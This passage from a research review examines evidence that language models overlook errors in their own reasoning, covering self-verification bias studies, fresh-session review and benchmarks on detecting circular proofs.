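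Training seems to be a large part of the cause. In most of the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets of reasoning data, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. After Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, its recovery rate on the word problems rose from 2% to 36% when the error was in its own turn. Models already trained to reason had little or no blind spot. The strongest models of December 2026 also reason at length, so this failure probably matters less for them.

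Tsui also shifted the internal activity of two small models while they processed errors in their own turns. The direction of the shift was the average difference between each model's activity in the two conditions. On the word problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's recovery rate from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activity in this direction, so it seems to work differently.

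The blind spot for planted errors doesn't show how often favouritism keeps models from correcting natural ones. When Tsui showed three small models their own natural errors in a user's message, they corrected only 4 to 11%. Some of those corrections might have happened on any second attempt. Missing knowledge could explain many of the remaining errors, though the experiment can't confirm this.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, addressed one weakness of this design by telling the model to audit its work in every condition. In the baseline, a wrong claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the other conditions, an exact copy also appeared in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these copies made the model significantly more likely to reject the claim explicitly.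 The most effective copy raised the rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Each combination had only 30 trials, and besides changing the label, the copy shows the model which claim to examine. In the baseline, the model has to find that claim itself. In a further test on Qwen2.5-72B, Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gain to setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, even without naming a source. The models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so the copies made them report errors more often but didn't necessarily make their answers more accurate. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) likewise reports that models rate identical outputs as more correct when these are presented as their own. It also reports that the higher ratings for code go mainly to incorrect solutions, and that more reasoning doesn't consistently help.

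### Continuing from a damaged solution

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached the apparently opposite conclusion that models robustly correct errors within a single response. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered a number, an operation or a phrase, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text. In one example, the alteration changed an overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay. Llama 3.3 70B then pointed out that the rate in the problem was 1.2, and got the right answer.

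The researchers also had each model continue altered openings that Llama 3.1 405B had written. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K word problems for five of the seven models.

| Model (2024 and 2025) | No alteration | Own opening, altered | Another model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95% | 42% | 39% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95% | 66% | 24% |
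| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 89% | 87% |

DeepSeek-R1 can fairly be called "robust," but the other six models lost an average of 62 points when they continued from their own altered openings.

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on damaged solutions to GSM8K problems. When the error was in the model's own turn, Llama recovered in 28% of cases and Qwen in 58% in Tsui's experiment, an average of about 43%. In Silver's, the rates were 43% and 42%, an average of about 42%. Tsui considers this low because the same models do much better when the error is in a user's message. Silver and colleagues, who didn't test that condition, consider it high compared with earlier claims that models can hardly correct themselves.

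The experiments also differ in how easily the model can recover from the error. Silver's alterations often contradict a number in the problem, and because the model has to look back at the problem to continue, it can recover without noticing the error. In one case, the altered opening said that a carton holds 20 servings of ice cream, and Nemo 12B divided by the correct figure, 15. The model in Silver's experiment also hasn't given a final answer yet, whereas in Tsui's trivial questions the error is the answer. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they introduced may be artificially easy to correct.

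Their comparison of openings is another test of favouritism. If models more readily accepted text in their own style, they would recover less often from their own openings than from another model's. On GSM8K, the two rates differed by no more than about four points for every model except QwQ, which recovered much more often from its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar style kept QwQ from starting its usual self-questioning. A text's position in the conversation therefore seems to matter more than its resemblance to the model's own writing.

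### Six models judging one another's mistakes

A model may catch few of its own errors because they are hard to spot, rather than because it favours its own work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well three models checked solutions to advanced mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had their lowest catch rates on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder for any model to detect.

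In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these effects with a much larger experiment. Six small open models, released between 2024 and 2026, answered five sets of questions about medical images, and each then judged whether its own answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. This figure is probably high for self-checks in general, because in a separate comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical images than for ordinary ones.

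To measure the own-error effect, the researchers then had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six. This produced 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers. Every judgement took place in a fresh context, and the prompt didn't name the answer's author. The statistical model they fitted has roughly this form:

log-odds of acceptance = verifier's leniency + how acceptable the author's errors are + dataset + extra for judging one's own error

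The first two terms account for lenient verifiers and hard-to-spot errors, so the last measures how much more readily a verifier accepts its own errors than other models'. Further terms allow for differences between individual questions and answers, and for a verifier being unusually lenient on a particular question.

Jin and colleagues report this extra acceptance as an odds ratio. The odds of acceptance are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a verifier accepts 50 out of 100 wrong answers from other models, the odds are 50/50, or 1. With an odds ratio of 2.32, its odds of accepting its own comparable wrong answers are 2.32 times as high, so it accepts about 70 out of 100. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each verifier, assuming it accepts half of the other models' wrong answers.

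| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 90% |

All six effects are statistically significant, so general leniency isn't the whole explanation.

A smaller experiment, with 1,200 answers, also included right answers. On average, the verifiers accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models' right answers. Much of the effect is therefore a preference for their own answers, right or wrong. The preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2 to 12), so the sum of the pass and catch rates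 was 7 points lower when the verifiers judged their own work. The gap between wrong and right answers varied widely between models, and was close to zero or negative for three of the six.

### Why authorship matters when the author is hidden

The verifiers weren't told who had written the answers, so labels naming the author can't have caused the effect. The verifiers might have recognized their own style, but the same pattern would appear if they repeated their original mistakes when checking. Suppose a model misreads a collapsed lung on a scan as pneumonia. If it misreads the scan the same way when checking, it will accept its own answer of "pneumonia" and reject another model's wrong answer of "tumour". It would appear to favour its own errors even though it would accept "pneumonia" from any model.

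The same mechanism would explain why verifiers accept their own right answers more often than other models', since some of the other models' right answers contradict what the verifier believes. The statistical model can't rule this out because it accounts for a verifier that is lenient on a whole question, but not for one that believes a particular wrong answer. One could test this by comparing how often a verifier accepts its own wrong answers and another model's when both gave the same wrong answer. If belief is the cause, the difference should disappear.

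Another of Jin's experiments supports this explanation. The models answered 1,503 questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. Only 8% of the new answers were right, and 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. Hiding the earlier answers rarely helped because the models misread the image in the same way.

New information can help if it bears directly on the disputed point. The researchers asked five models to judge claims about whether a marked region lay left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. The models judged correctly in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the prompt gave the coordinate that settles the question, and 44% when it gave the other coordinate, which is true but irrelevant. The relevant coordinate was enough to judge every claim correctly, so these models were also poor at using information they had.

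Jin and colleagues used this idea to design MirageCheck, a check for answers that the model has already accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer. If one answer puts a lesion in the left lung and the other in the right, the model writes a neutral question about which side the lesion is on. It answers that question from the image in a fresh context, without seeing the earlier answers. Finally, it chooses which of the two answers this observation supports, without knowing which was the original.

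The next table compares four checks. Its pass and catch rates follow from the averages that Jin and colleagues report across all models and datasets.

| Check | Catch rate | Pass rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer directly | 27% | 84% | 1.11 |
| Solve again without seeing the answer, then compare | 10% | 95% | 1.05 |
| Describe the image first, then judge the answer | 41% | 74% | 1.16 |
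| MirageCheck | 60% | 62% | 1.22 |

Solving the problem again was the worst check, because a repeated error looked like confirmation. MirageCheck caught errors at more than twice the rate of direct judgement, but it also rejected many more right answers. When the models revised their answers five times using their own verdicts, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with direct judgement but barely changed with MirageCheck, ending at 41.3%.

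### Review in a fresh session

If the conversation that produced a text biases the reviewer, reviewing the text in a new conversation should help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, then reviewed them under four conditions, three times each. The last column of the table, F1, combines the other two into a single score.

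| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | 28% | 26% | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | 23% | 21% | 21.7 |
| Fresh session with the original prompt | 22% | 27% | 23.8 |
| Fresh session with the text alone | 27% | 32% | 28.6 |

The second review in the same session controls for the benefit of reviewing twice. The fresh session with the original prompt tests whether knowing the user's request helps.

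The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session with the text alone beat all three alternatives. In the second version, only its advantage over a second review in the same session is statistically significant (p = 0.004). Its advantage over a single review in the same session, the comparison that matters most in practice, could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Song excluded one run of the single-review condition because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that they came from the model. With that run included, the difference would be significant.

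Even the remaining advantage is uncertain. The model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh one, but the scoring software compared the reviews' wording with Korean descriptions of the errors. The second reviewer could also see the first review, and leaving out problems already listed there would lower its score even if it had noticed them.

The experiment also provides little evidence about errors caused by missing knowledge, because its errors were planted. For example, one script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created. A model that knows Anthropic created it can catch the error in any session. If the model believed OpenAI did, starting a new session wouldn't correct that belief.

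### A spectral account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation of Tsui's result. A model's internal state changes at each step as it writes, and a matrix can describe how a small disturbance early in the text affects the state later. The matrix's spectral radius, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, repeatedly applying the matrix shrinks disturbances toward zero. If ρ is above 1, some disturbances grow.

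Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1, because an error then grows until the model treats it as correct. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if its relative effect on the model's internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The paper's main evidence is a comparison of four language models. The two without reasoning training had ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64% and 62%, while the two with it had ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 10% and 7%. This fits the theory, but it fits Tsui's explanation equally well, since training alone could have caused the difference in blind spots. The paper also reports that its predictions were accurate to within 3.2%, but the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, and the 3.2% describes how closely a fitted line matches the data.

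The argument has more serious problems:

- The proof about "Wait" derives the condition that its effect must be smaller than the threshold, but the theorem requires it to be larger.
- The threshold is zero or negative when ρ is at least 1, which is exactly when the theory predicts a blind spot. The paper tests "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where there should be nothing to correct.
- The main results give an average blind spot of 64.5% for the four models before any intervention. The paper's own figures for those models average about 36%.

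The theory also doesn't explain why an error in the user's message doesn't grow in the same way, even though the model processes that text with the same layers. For now, the spectral account is a conjecture, and Tsui's training experiments are better evidence about the cause.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Using a different model as the checker can help because it isn't judging its own work and may have information that the first model lacks. Lu and colleagues had 21 models from 2024 and 2025 check their own answers, those of related models and those of models from other families. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from other families. It also helped less when the solver's and the verifier's answers were more alike. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and related models,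 but slightly fewer from other families.

This pattern could arise without favouritism. The errors a strong model still makes are likely to be hard to catch, and when it checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models whose errors are easier to catch. Lu and colleagues also point out that the newer models already check themselves while solving. A further self-check then has only the errors that the earlier checks missed left to catch.

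| Cause of the accepted error | Fresh context | Different model | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient to everyone | Unlikely to help | Helps if that model is a better judge | Helps only if the verifier uses it |
| Lenient to its own work | Should help if the conversation causes the bias | Should help | Not required |
| Missing knowledge | Doesn't help | Helps if that model has the knowledge | Helps if it settles the disputed point |

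A stricter prompt can also make a model less lenient in general, but the model then tends to reject more correct answers, as Liu and colleagues found with scientific claims.

Checking in a fresh context takes little effort, so it is a reasonable first step, but the evidence for it is modest. Song found no clear advantage over a single review in the same session, and Samanta and colleagues found that hiding the solution helped only slightly on average. For errors that a model makes consistently, Jin's results suggest that another model or new information works better. Another model is less dependable than new information because, as Iyengar found, models share many mistakes.

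## Do models recognise circular arguments?

Most tests of self-checking measure how often a verifier accepts a wrong answer. They can't show whether it detects circular arguments, because a circular argument can have a true conclusion, as the faulty isosceles proof does. Testing for that requires reasoning in which the circularity itself is labelled. Two benchmarks contain planted faults with this label, and three studies classify the faults in proofs that models wrote. In most of them, the models judge reasoning that isn't their own, and the definition of "circular" varies.

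### Solutions that return to an earlier step

The earliest of these tests, from January 2025, is the circular-logic category in the benchmark by Song and colleagues. GPT-4o altered 758 correct solutions to mathematics problems so that reasoning that went from A to B instead went from A to C, back to A and then to B. On average, 2.8 of the 10.3 steps in an altered solution count as errors. The verifier labels every step, and its score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the faulty steps and one for recognising the sound ones. Random guessing scores about 50.

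The human score of 81.7 comes from one volunteer who labelled 50 solutions. GPT-4o, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 62 and 64, and 14 open process reward models averaged 52.9. A more detailed table in the same paper implies an average of 49.9 for the open models, because it gives much lower scores for two of them. The table below shows pass and catch rates for single steps. Its last column gives the sum of the two rates over all nine categories of the benchmark.

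| Model (2024 and early 2025) | Pass rate | Catch rate | Sum | Sum for all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 66% | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| o1-mini | 81% | 47% | 1.27 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 57% | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 83% | 44% | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94% | 23% | 1.17 | 1.33 |

All five models did worse on circular logic than on the benchmark as a whole. (The figures for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 come from only about 48 of the 758 solutions.) But this category tests for redundancy, so a verifier that accepts every true step will lose marks. Song and colleagues point out that the usual training data for process reward models labels redundant steps "neutral" rather than "incorrect", so training did little to teach these models to reject them.

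A verifier that was good at this task might still misjudge the isosceles proof by flagging line 5, which repeats an equality from line 3. The fault is in line 3, because line 5 is the conclusion and would appear in a sound proof too.

Another category in the benchmark is closer to that fault. It contains 756 solutions from which GPT-4o removed a premise or condition that the reasoning needed. GPT-4o scored 62.5 on these and the open process reward models averaged 54.4, so they detected missing premises about as well as loops. None of the models was judging its own attempt at a problem in either category, although GPT-4o was judging changes it had been told to make.

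Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEDPRMBENCH*, applied the circular category to medicine. Language models planted faults in chains of medical reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. The researchers describe the alteration in this category as injecting a circular argument, which sounds closer to the strict meaning. For example, a clinician would be arguing in a circle if they read a shadow on a scan as an infection because the patient has pneumonia, then diagnosed pneumonia because the scan shows an infection. But the researchers also present the category as a clinical version of the one in mathematics, so it may include plain repetition.

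The scores in this category are weak evidence about circularity, because each one covers whole chains that may contain other faults. Five small open medical models scored between 47.0 and 57.9, each within about a point of its overall score. The best prompted model, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4 overall. The strongest prompted models did worse on redundancy and planted distractors than on circular chains.

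Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on their own data. It scored 86.6 overall but failed to catch nearly half of the errors in which a prerequisite step was missing. Training on examples of these errors raised its detection rate for them by only 7.4 points. This is discouraging for detecting circular arguments, because a verifier has to notice the same kind of gap in line 3 of the isosceles proof.

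### How often models write circular proofs

Tests with planted faults don't measure how often models' own arguments are circular. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) studied this using 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven evaluators, who were former olympiad medallists or had doctoral-level training, read solutions by o1, o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0. At most 3.8% of any model's solutions were correct. The evaluators labelled the fallacies in the rest, including "begging the question", which they defined as assuming the conclusion instead of giving evidence for it.

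The models' most common fault was inventing false facts, followed by proposing a method without showing that it worked. Circular reasoning was not among the main faults, but it was more common in geometry than in other subjects. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that this is because more geometry problems can be solved by logical statements alone, without algebra. Familiarity may also contribute, since many facts in school geometry are so well known that a model can mistakenly use the one it is supposed to prove.

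Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, found a similar pattern in ten models on 200 easier problems, from middle school to university level. A judge model sorted the faults into ten kinds, and a proof could have several. Invalid deductions, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs dominated, while circular reasoning was one of the less common kinds. One of the two circular proofs they reproduce is an attempt to prove a basic theorem of geometry.

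The most exact counts come from *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), which had models prove 245 statements from undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. It uses the strict definition of circular reasoning, which includes premises that are merely equivalent to the conclusion. For two of the models, it sorts every failed proof by its main error.

| Model (2026) | Failed proofs | Circular proofs | Share of failures | Share of all 245 proofs |
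|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 94 | 4 | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 177 | 11 | 6.2% | 4.5% |

(GPT-5.5-xhigh is GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.) The stronger model wrote fewer circular proofs, but it also wrote fewer faulty proofs of most kinds. These counts are probably too low, because any circular proof that the automatic verifier accepted was counted as a success.

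### Circular, or only incomplete?

The counts also depend on how one distinguishes a circular argument from an ordinary gap. One solution that Mahdavi and colleagues label circular concerns a polynomial P(x, y, z) that keeps its value under three substitutions, such as replacing z by xy − z. The task is to prove that P depends only on t = x² + y² + z² − xyz. The model showed that t keeps its value under all three substitutions, then concluded that P must depend only on t because P also keeps its value.

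The calculation shows that every polynomial in t is unchanged by the substitutions, but the problem asks for the converse, that nothing else is. The evaluators called this begging the question because the last step asserts what the model had to prove. Another reader could fairly call it an unjustified leap, or a confusion between a statement and its converse.

The third line of the isosceles proof has the same ambiguity. Kong and colleagues could classify it as circular reasoning, an unjustified assumption or an unjustified logical leap, but they give each failed proof only one label. They found 13 logical leaps and 10 unjustified assumptions among GPT-5.5's failures. If some of those proofs assumed the conclusion, the number of circular proofs could be well above four.

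Circular arguments can be hard to spot. In one reported example, a model tried to prove that a relation was a partial order. A partial order is a relation, such as "is a divisor of", that satisfies three conditions. One is antisymmetry, which means that two different things can't each stand in the relation to the other. The model argued that the relation was antisymmetric because it contained no cycles. In that setting the two claims are equivalent, and the model had justified the absence of cycles by assuming that the relation was a partial order, which is what it was trying to prove.

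### Judging other models' proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested whether their five models could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The correct solutions came from the website Art of Problem Solving, and the models wrote the incorrect ones. A model probably judged some of its own solutions, but the results don't separate these from the others.

| Model (2024 and early 2025) | Pass rate | Catch rate | Sum |
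|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 57% | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 52% | 50% | 1.02 |
| o1 | 31% | 61% | 0.92 |
| o1-mini | 36% | 55% | 0.91 |
| o3-mini | 26% | 69% | 0.95 |

All five sums are close to 1, which is the value uninformative verdicts would give. When the researchers showed the models a correct and an incorrect solution side by side and told them that exactly one was correct, the models chose the right one 46 to 57% of the time.

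These results combine all the fallacies, so circular solutions could have been easier or harder to judge than the rest. The comparison is also flawed because people wrote the correct solutions and models wrote the incorrect ones. A bias towards text in a model's style could therefore have hidden some ability to find errors. Such a bias would explain better than guessing why three of the five models accepted incorrect solutions more often than correct ones.

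By July 2026 the best models were clearly above chance. Kong and colleagues collected 888 model-written proofs of advanced theorems, and people with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors in each. Eleven models then judged the proofs. The proofs came from a range of models and the results pool them, so this again mostly tests how well models judge other models' work.

The next table shows five of the eleven. The fourth column gives the share of accepted proofs that are wrong if half of all the proofs are valid. This share is (1 − c)/(s + 1 − c), where s is the pass rate and c is the catch rate. For GPT-5.5-xhigh, it is 0.267/(0.789 + 0.267), or about 25%.

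| Model (2026) | Pass rate | Catch rate | Accepted proofs that are wrong | Average credit for a correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 25% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 27% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 35% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 39% | 0.92 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 39% | 0.79 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost every valid proof but also 62% of the invalid ones, so its approval is weaker evidence that a proof is valid than GPT-5.5's is. Proofs counted as invalid even if their only flaw was a small, repairable slip, so some of the invalid proofs it accepted were nearly right.

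The last column is based on a second set of scores, for which another model compared the verifier's reasons with the experts' notes. A rejection scored 1 if it identified everything that mattered, 0.75 if it found the first fatal error but was otherwise incomplete, and 0.5 if it missed the real problem. When Claude Opus 4.8 rejected an invalid proof, its reasons usually matched the experts'. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly twice as many invalid proofs, but its reasons were less accurate on average.

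### The circular proofs that got through

GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 invalid proofs, 66.1% of which contained reasoning errors, according to the main text of the paper. This category includes circular arguments along with other errors, so the percentage alone doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 misses circularity. The appendix divides the category further.

| Main error in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
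|---|---|---|
| Unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 |
| Computational error | 15 | 32 |
| False mathematical claim | 5 | 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 |
| All other errors | 38 | 99 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

Only three of the 112 were circular. The paper doesn't report how many of the 888 proofs were circular, so we can't calculate a catch rate. But both models judged the same proofs, and Intern-S2 accepted six circular ones, so there were at least six. GPT-5.5, which accepted three, must therefore have rejected at least half of the circular proofs.

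The true figure could be much higher. The number of accepted proofs and the catch rate imply that about 420 proofs were invalid. If 4 to 6% of those were circular, as in the failed proofs that the two models wrote themselves, there were about 18 to 26 circular proofs. GPT-5.5 would then have caught 83 to 88% of them, compared with 73% of all invalid proofs. On this estimate, circular arguments are easier to catch than most errors. The estimate is a guess, though, because the 888 proofs came from other models and had been selected.

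Before the experts labelled the proofs, Kong and colleagues had Intern-S2 judge each candidate several times. They kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied and removed those it judged easily. A circular proof that Intern-S2 accepted every time would have looked easy by this measure, so the benchmark probably contains few of the arguments that matter most for self-checking, those that the same model accepts however often it checks.

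Making a verifier stricter about unproved claims also risks making it reject valid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example in objecting to a conventional omission. In the isosceles proof, a verifier strict enough to reject line 3 might also wrongly reject line 4 for using the rule for congruent triangles.

This benchmark's rules are unclear about which results a proof may use. Models writing proofs may cite any result famous enough to have a Wikipedia page, and the base-angle theorem has one. Models judging proofs may accept a claim only if the proof justifies it. Neither rule explicitly bars a proof from citing the famous theorem it is meant to prove, although any mathematician would take this restriction for granted.

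The same models can also be better at avoiding a fault than at detecting it in other models' proofs. GPT-5.5's own failures included only two proofs with structural errors, such as a missing case, but it accepted 25 proofs by other models with such errors. On 31 of the hardest problems, models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78 across the eleven models). But they also tended to reject more valid ones, so their overall judgement was hardly better.

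### Training a verifier and asking it eight times

Kong and colleagues built a better verifier by training Intern-S2 on about 2,000 expert assessments. The reward depended on both the verdict and the reasons for it, as in the training of DeepSeekMath-V2. They tested each stage on 94 proofs kept out of the training data.

| Verifier | Pass rate | Catch rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2 before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 1.28 |
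| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 1.33 |
| Reward for the right reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 1.38 |
| More expert assessments | 56.8% | 79.8% | 1.37 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 1.58 |
| Eight checks, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 1.64 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 1.43 |

The largest improvement came from the repaired proofs. Most of the proofs that experts had assessed were faulty, so the verifier had learned to reject too much. To balance the data, the researchers had models fix about 1,200 faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added the results as examples of valid proofs. Other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, decided whether the repairs had worked. This is a weak point because those models accept more than a quarter of invalid proofs. If they missed a repaired proof that was still circular, the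 verifier learned to accept that kind of argument.

The final stage runs the verifier eight times on each proof and, like block verification, rejects the proof if any run rejects it. This suits errors that are hard to see, which the verifier catches in perhaps one run out of eight.

Most repeat readings returned the same verdict as the first. If the eight readings were independent, a verifier that accepts 81.4% of valid proofs in one reading would accept a valid proof eight times in a row only 19% of the time (0.814⁸), and almost no invalid proof would pass all eight. The verifier actually accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and 15% of invalid ones in all eight readings. This consistency helps when the proof is valid, but the invalid proofs that passed all eight would probably have passed a ninth.

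If half the proofs were valid, about 16% of those the final verifier accepted would be wrong, compared with 22% after a single check. With only 94 proofs in the set, each one changes these rates by a percentage point or more. In normal use the verifier also sees a reference solution, which the models in the larger comparison didn't have. If it had one in this test, some of its lead over GPT-5.5 came from the reference solution.

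### A model that found the circularity in its own proof

In a study by Guo and colleagues, a model recognised a circular argument in its own proof. The study used a May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge of proofs by ten models, including the preview itself. In the opening example, the preview judged a proof it had written, found that the proof treats the conclusion as an already known condition, and labelled the fault circular reasoning.

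So a self-check can catch a circular argument, but the conditions here were favourable. The judge read its own finished proof in a separate session, where it was presented as a "student's answer". Its instructions listed ten kinds of fault, including "using the conclusion (or an equivalent reformulation) as a hidden or explicit premise", whereas a model that rereads its work in the middle of a chain of thought has no such list.

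The judge was also reliable in general. Human annotators assessed 60 proofs from each of four models, including the judge itself. The correlation between their verdicts and the judge's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.87 for the judge's own proofs and between 0.72 and 0.91 for the other models' proofs. On these mostly easier problems, Gemini judged its own proofs about as well as the others. The annotators checked only whether each proof was right, not what kind of fault it had, so these correlations don't measure how accurately the judge applied the label "circular".

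When the judge and the annotators disagreed, the judge was usually too strict. It rejected one correct proof about divisibility by 11 because the proof used standard rules of remainders that the question hadn't listed. GPT-5.5 raised the same kind of false alarm a year later.

Two other judges, used for comparison, were more lenient. DeepSeek-R1-0528 accepted 56.5% of its own proofs, while Gemini accepted 37.0% of them. This gap of 19.5 points between the judges is larger than their average gap of 12.5 points on the other nine models' proofs, which is consistent with some favouritism by DeepSeek. But the gap on o1's proofs was 17 points, so the larger gap on DeepSeek's proofs may be due to chance. The gap on Gemini's proofs was 12 points, which shows no sign of Gemini favouring itself.

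Guo and colleagues also tried to prevent faults by adding instructions to the original request. In one version, they told the model to draft the proof, check the logic of every step and rethink any that failed. In another, they demanded complete rigour and told the model to prove any non-trivial theorem from basic knowledge instead of citing it. A third version combined the two. The table shows the share of proofs that the Gemini judge accepted.

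| Model (2025) | No extra instruction | Check each step | Prove every theorem used | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 24.5% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.0% | 36.0% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

The second instruction should help most against circular proofs. A model that has to prove the base-angle theorem before using it can no longer assume the theorem as a known fact, though it could still give another circular proof. Yet on its own, this instruction raised the score of only one model. The combined version raised all three scores, but by at most 4.5 points. Each model wrote one proof per problem, so a difference of four points is eight proofs out of 200 and could easily be chance. The choice of judge affected the scores far more. For the same DeepSeek proofs, the three judges reported success rates of 37.0%,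 56.5% and 65.5%.

The prompts targeted invalid logic, vagueness and incompleteness, and the researchers don't report how many circular proofs remained. The prompts may have removed several circular proofs while other faults kept the scores down.

### A direct test

None of these five studies compares how often a model catches circular arguments in its own reasoning with how often it catches them in other models' reasoning. Researchers could measure this with methods they already use for other errors.

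The first task is to collect circular arguments that models wrote without being told to. Planted ones are easier to obtain but may be easier to spot, as with the altered numbers in tests of self-correction. About 100 natural examples would be enough to estimate a catch rate to within ten percentage points either way. At the rates Kong and colleagues found, collecting that many would take about 2,200 proofs from a model like Intern-S2 or 6,000 from one like GPT-5.5. Geometry problems would probably produce them faster. Experts would have to confirm each example by naming the premise that assumes the conclusion, and they would need a list of the results the proof may use.

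The test should include two other proofs for each circular one. The first is a sound proof of the same theorem, which measures how often the verifier accepts correct proofs. The second has an unsupported premise that doesn't restate the conclusion. If the verifier catches both kinds of faulty proof equally often, it detects missing support but doesn't identify circularity specifically, though that may be all a user needs.

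The model that wrote each proof would judge it in the original session and again in a fresh one, and several other models would judge it in fresh sessions. Each model would judge the proof both with and without the list of permitted results. A rejection would count only if it identified the premise at fault. The statistical method that Jin and colleagues used for medical images could then separate how lenient a verifier is in general, how hard each model's errors are to detect, and any extra leniency the verifier shows towards its own errors.

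| Possible result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The author misses the circularity in the original session but finds it in a fresh one | The earlier conversation influences the check |
| The author misses it in both sessions, but other models find it | The author favours its own work or still holds the belief that led to the argument |
| All the models miss it until they get the list of permitted results | They can compare a premise with a list but don't know which premises the task allows |
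| All the models miss it even with the list | They don't notice that the premise and the conclusion are equivalent |

The last two results would be the easiest to act on. If the list is enough, a developer could supply one with every problem, as a proof assistant's library does. If it isn't, a program would have to test whether any single premise implies the conclusion, which requires first translating the proof into formal logic.

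## When re-checking turns into repetition

Most re-checks leave the answer unchanged, and the model then moves on. Sometimes, however, it returns to the same point until it reaches its length limit and never gives an answer. Asking a model to check more could therefore push it into a repetition loop. In some loops, every pass relies on the same mistaken assumption, so the check is also circular.

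### How often models loop

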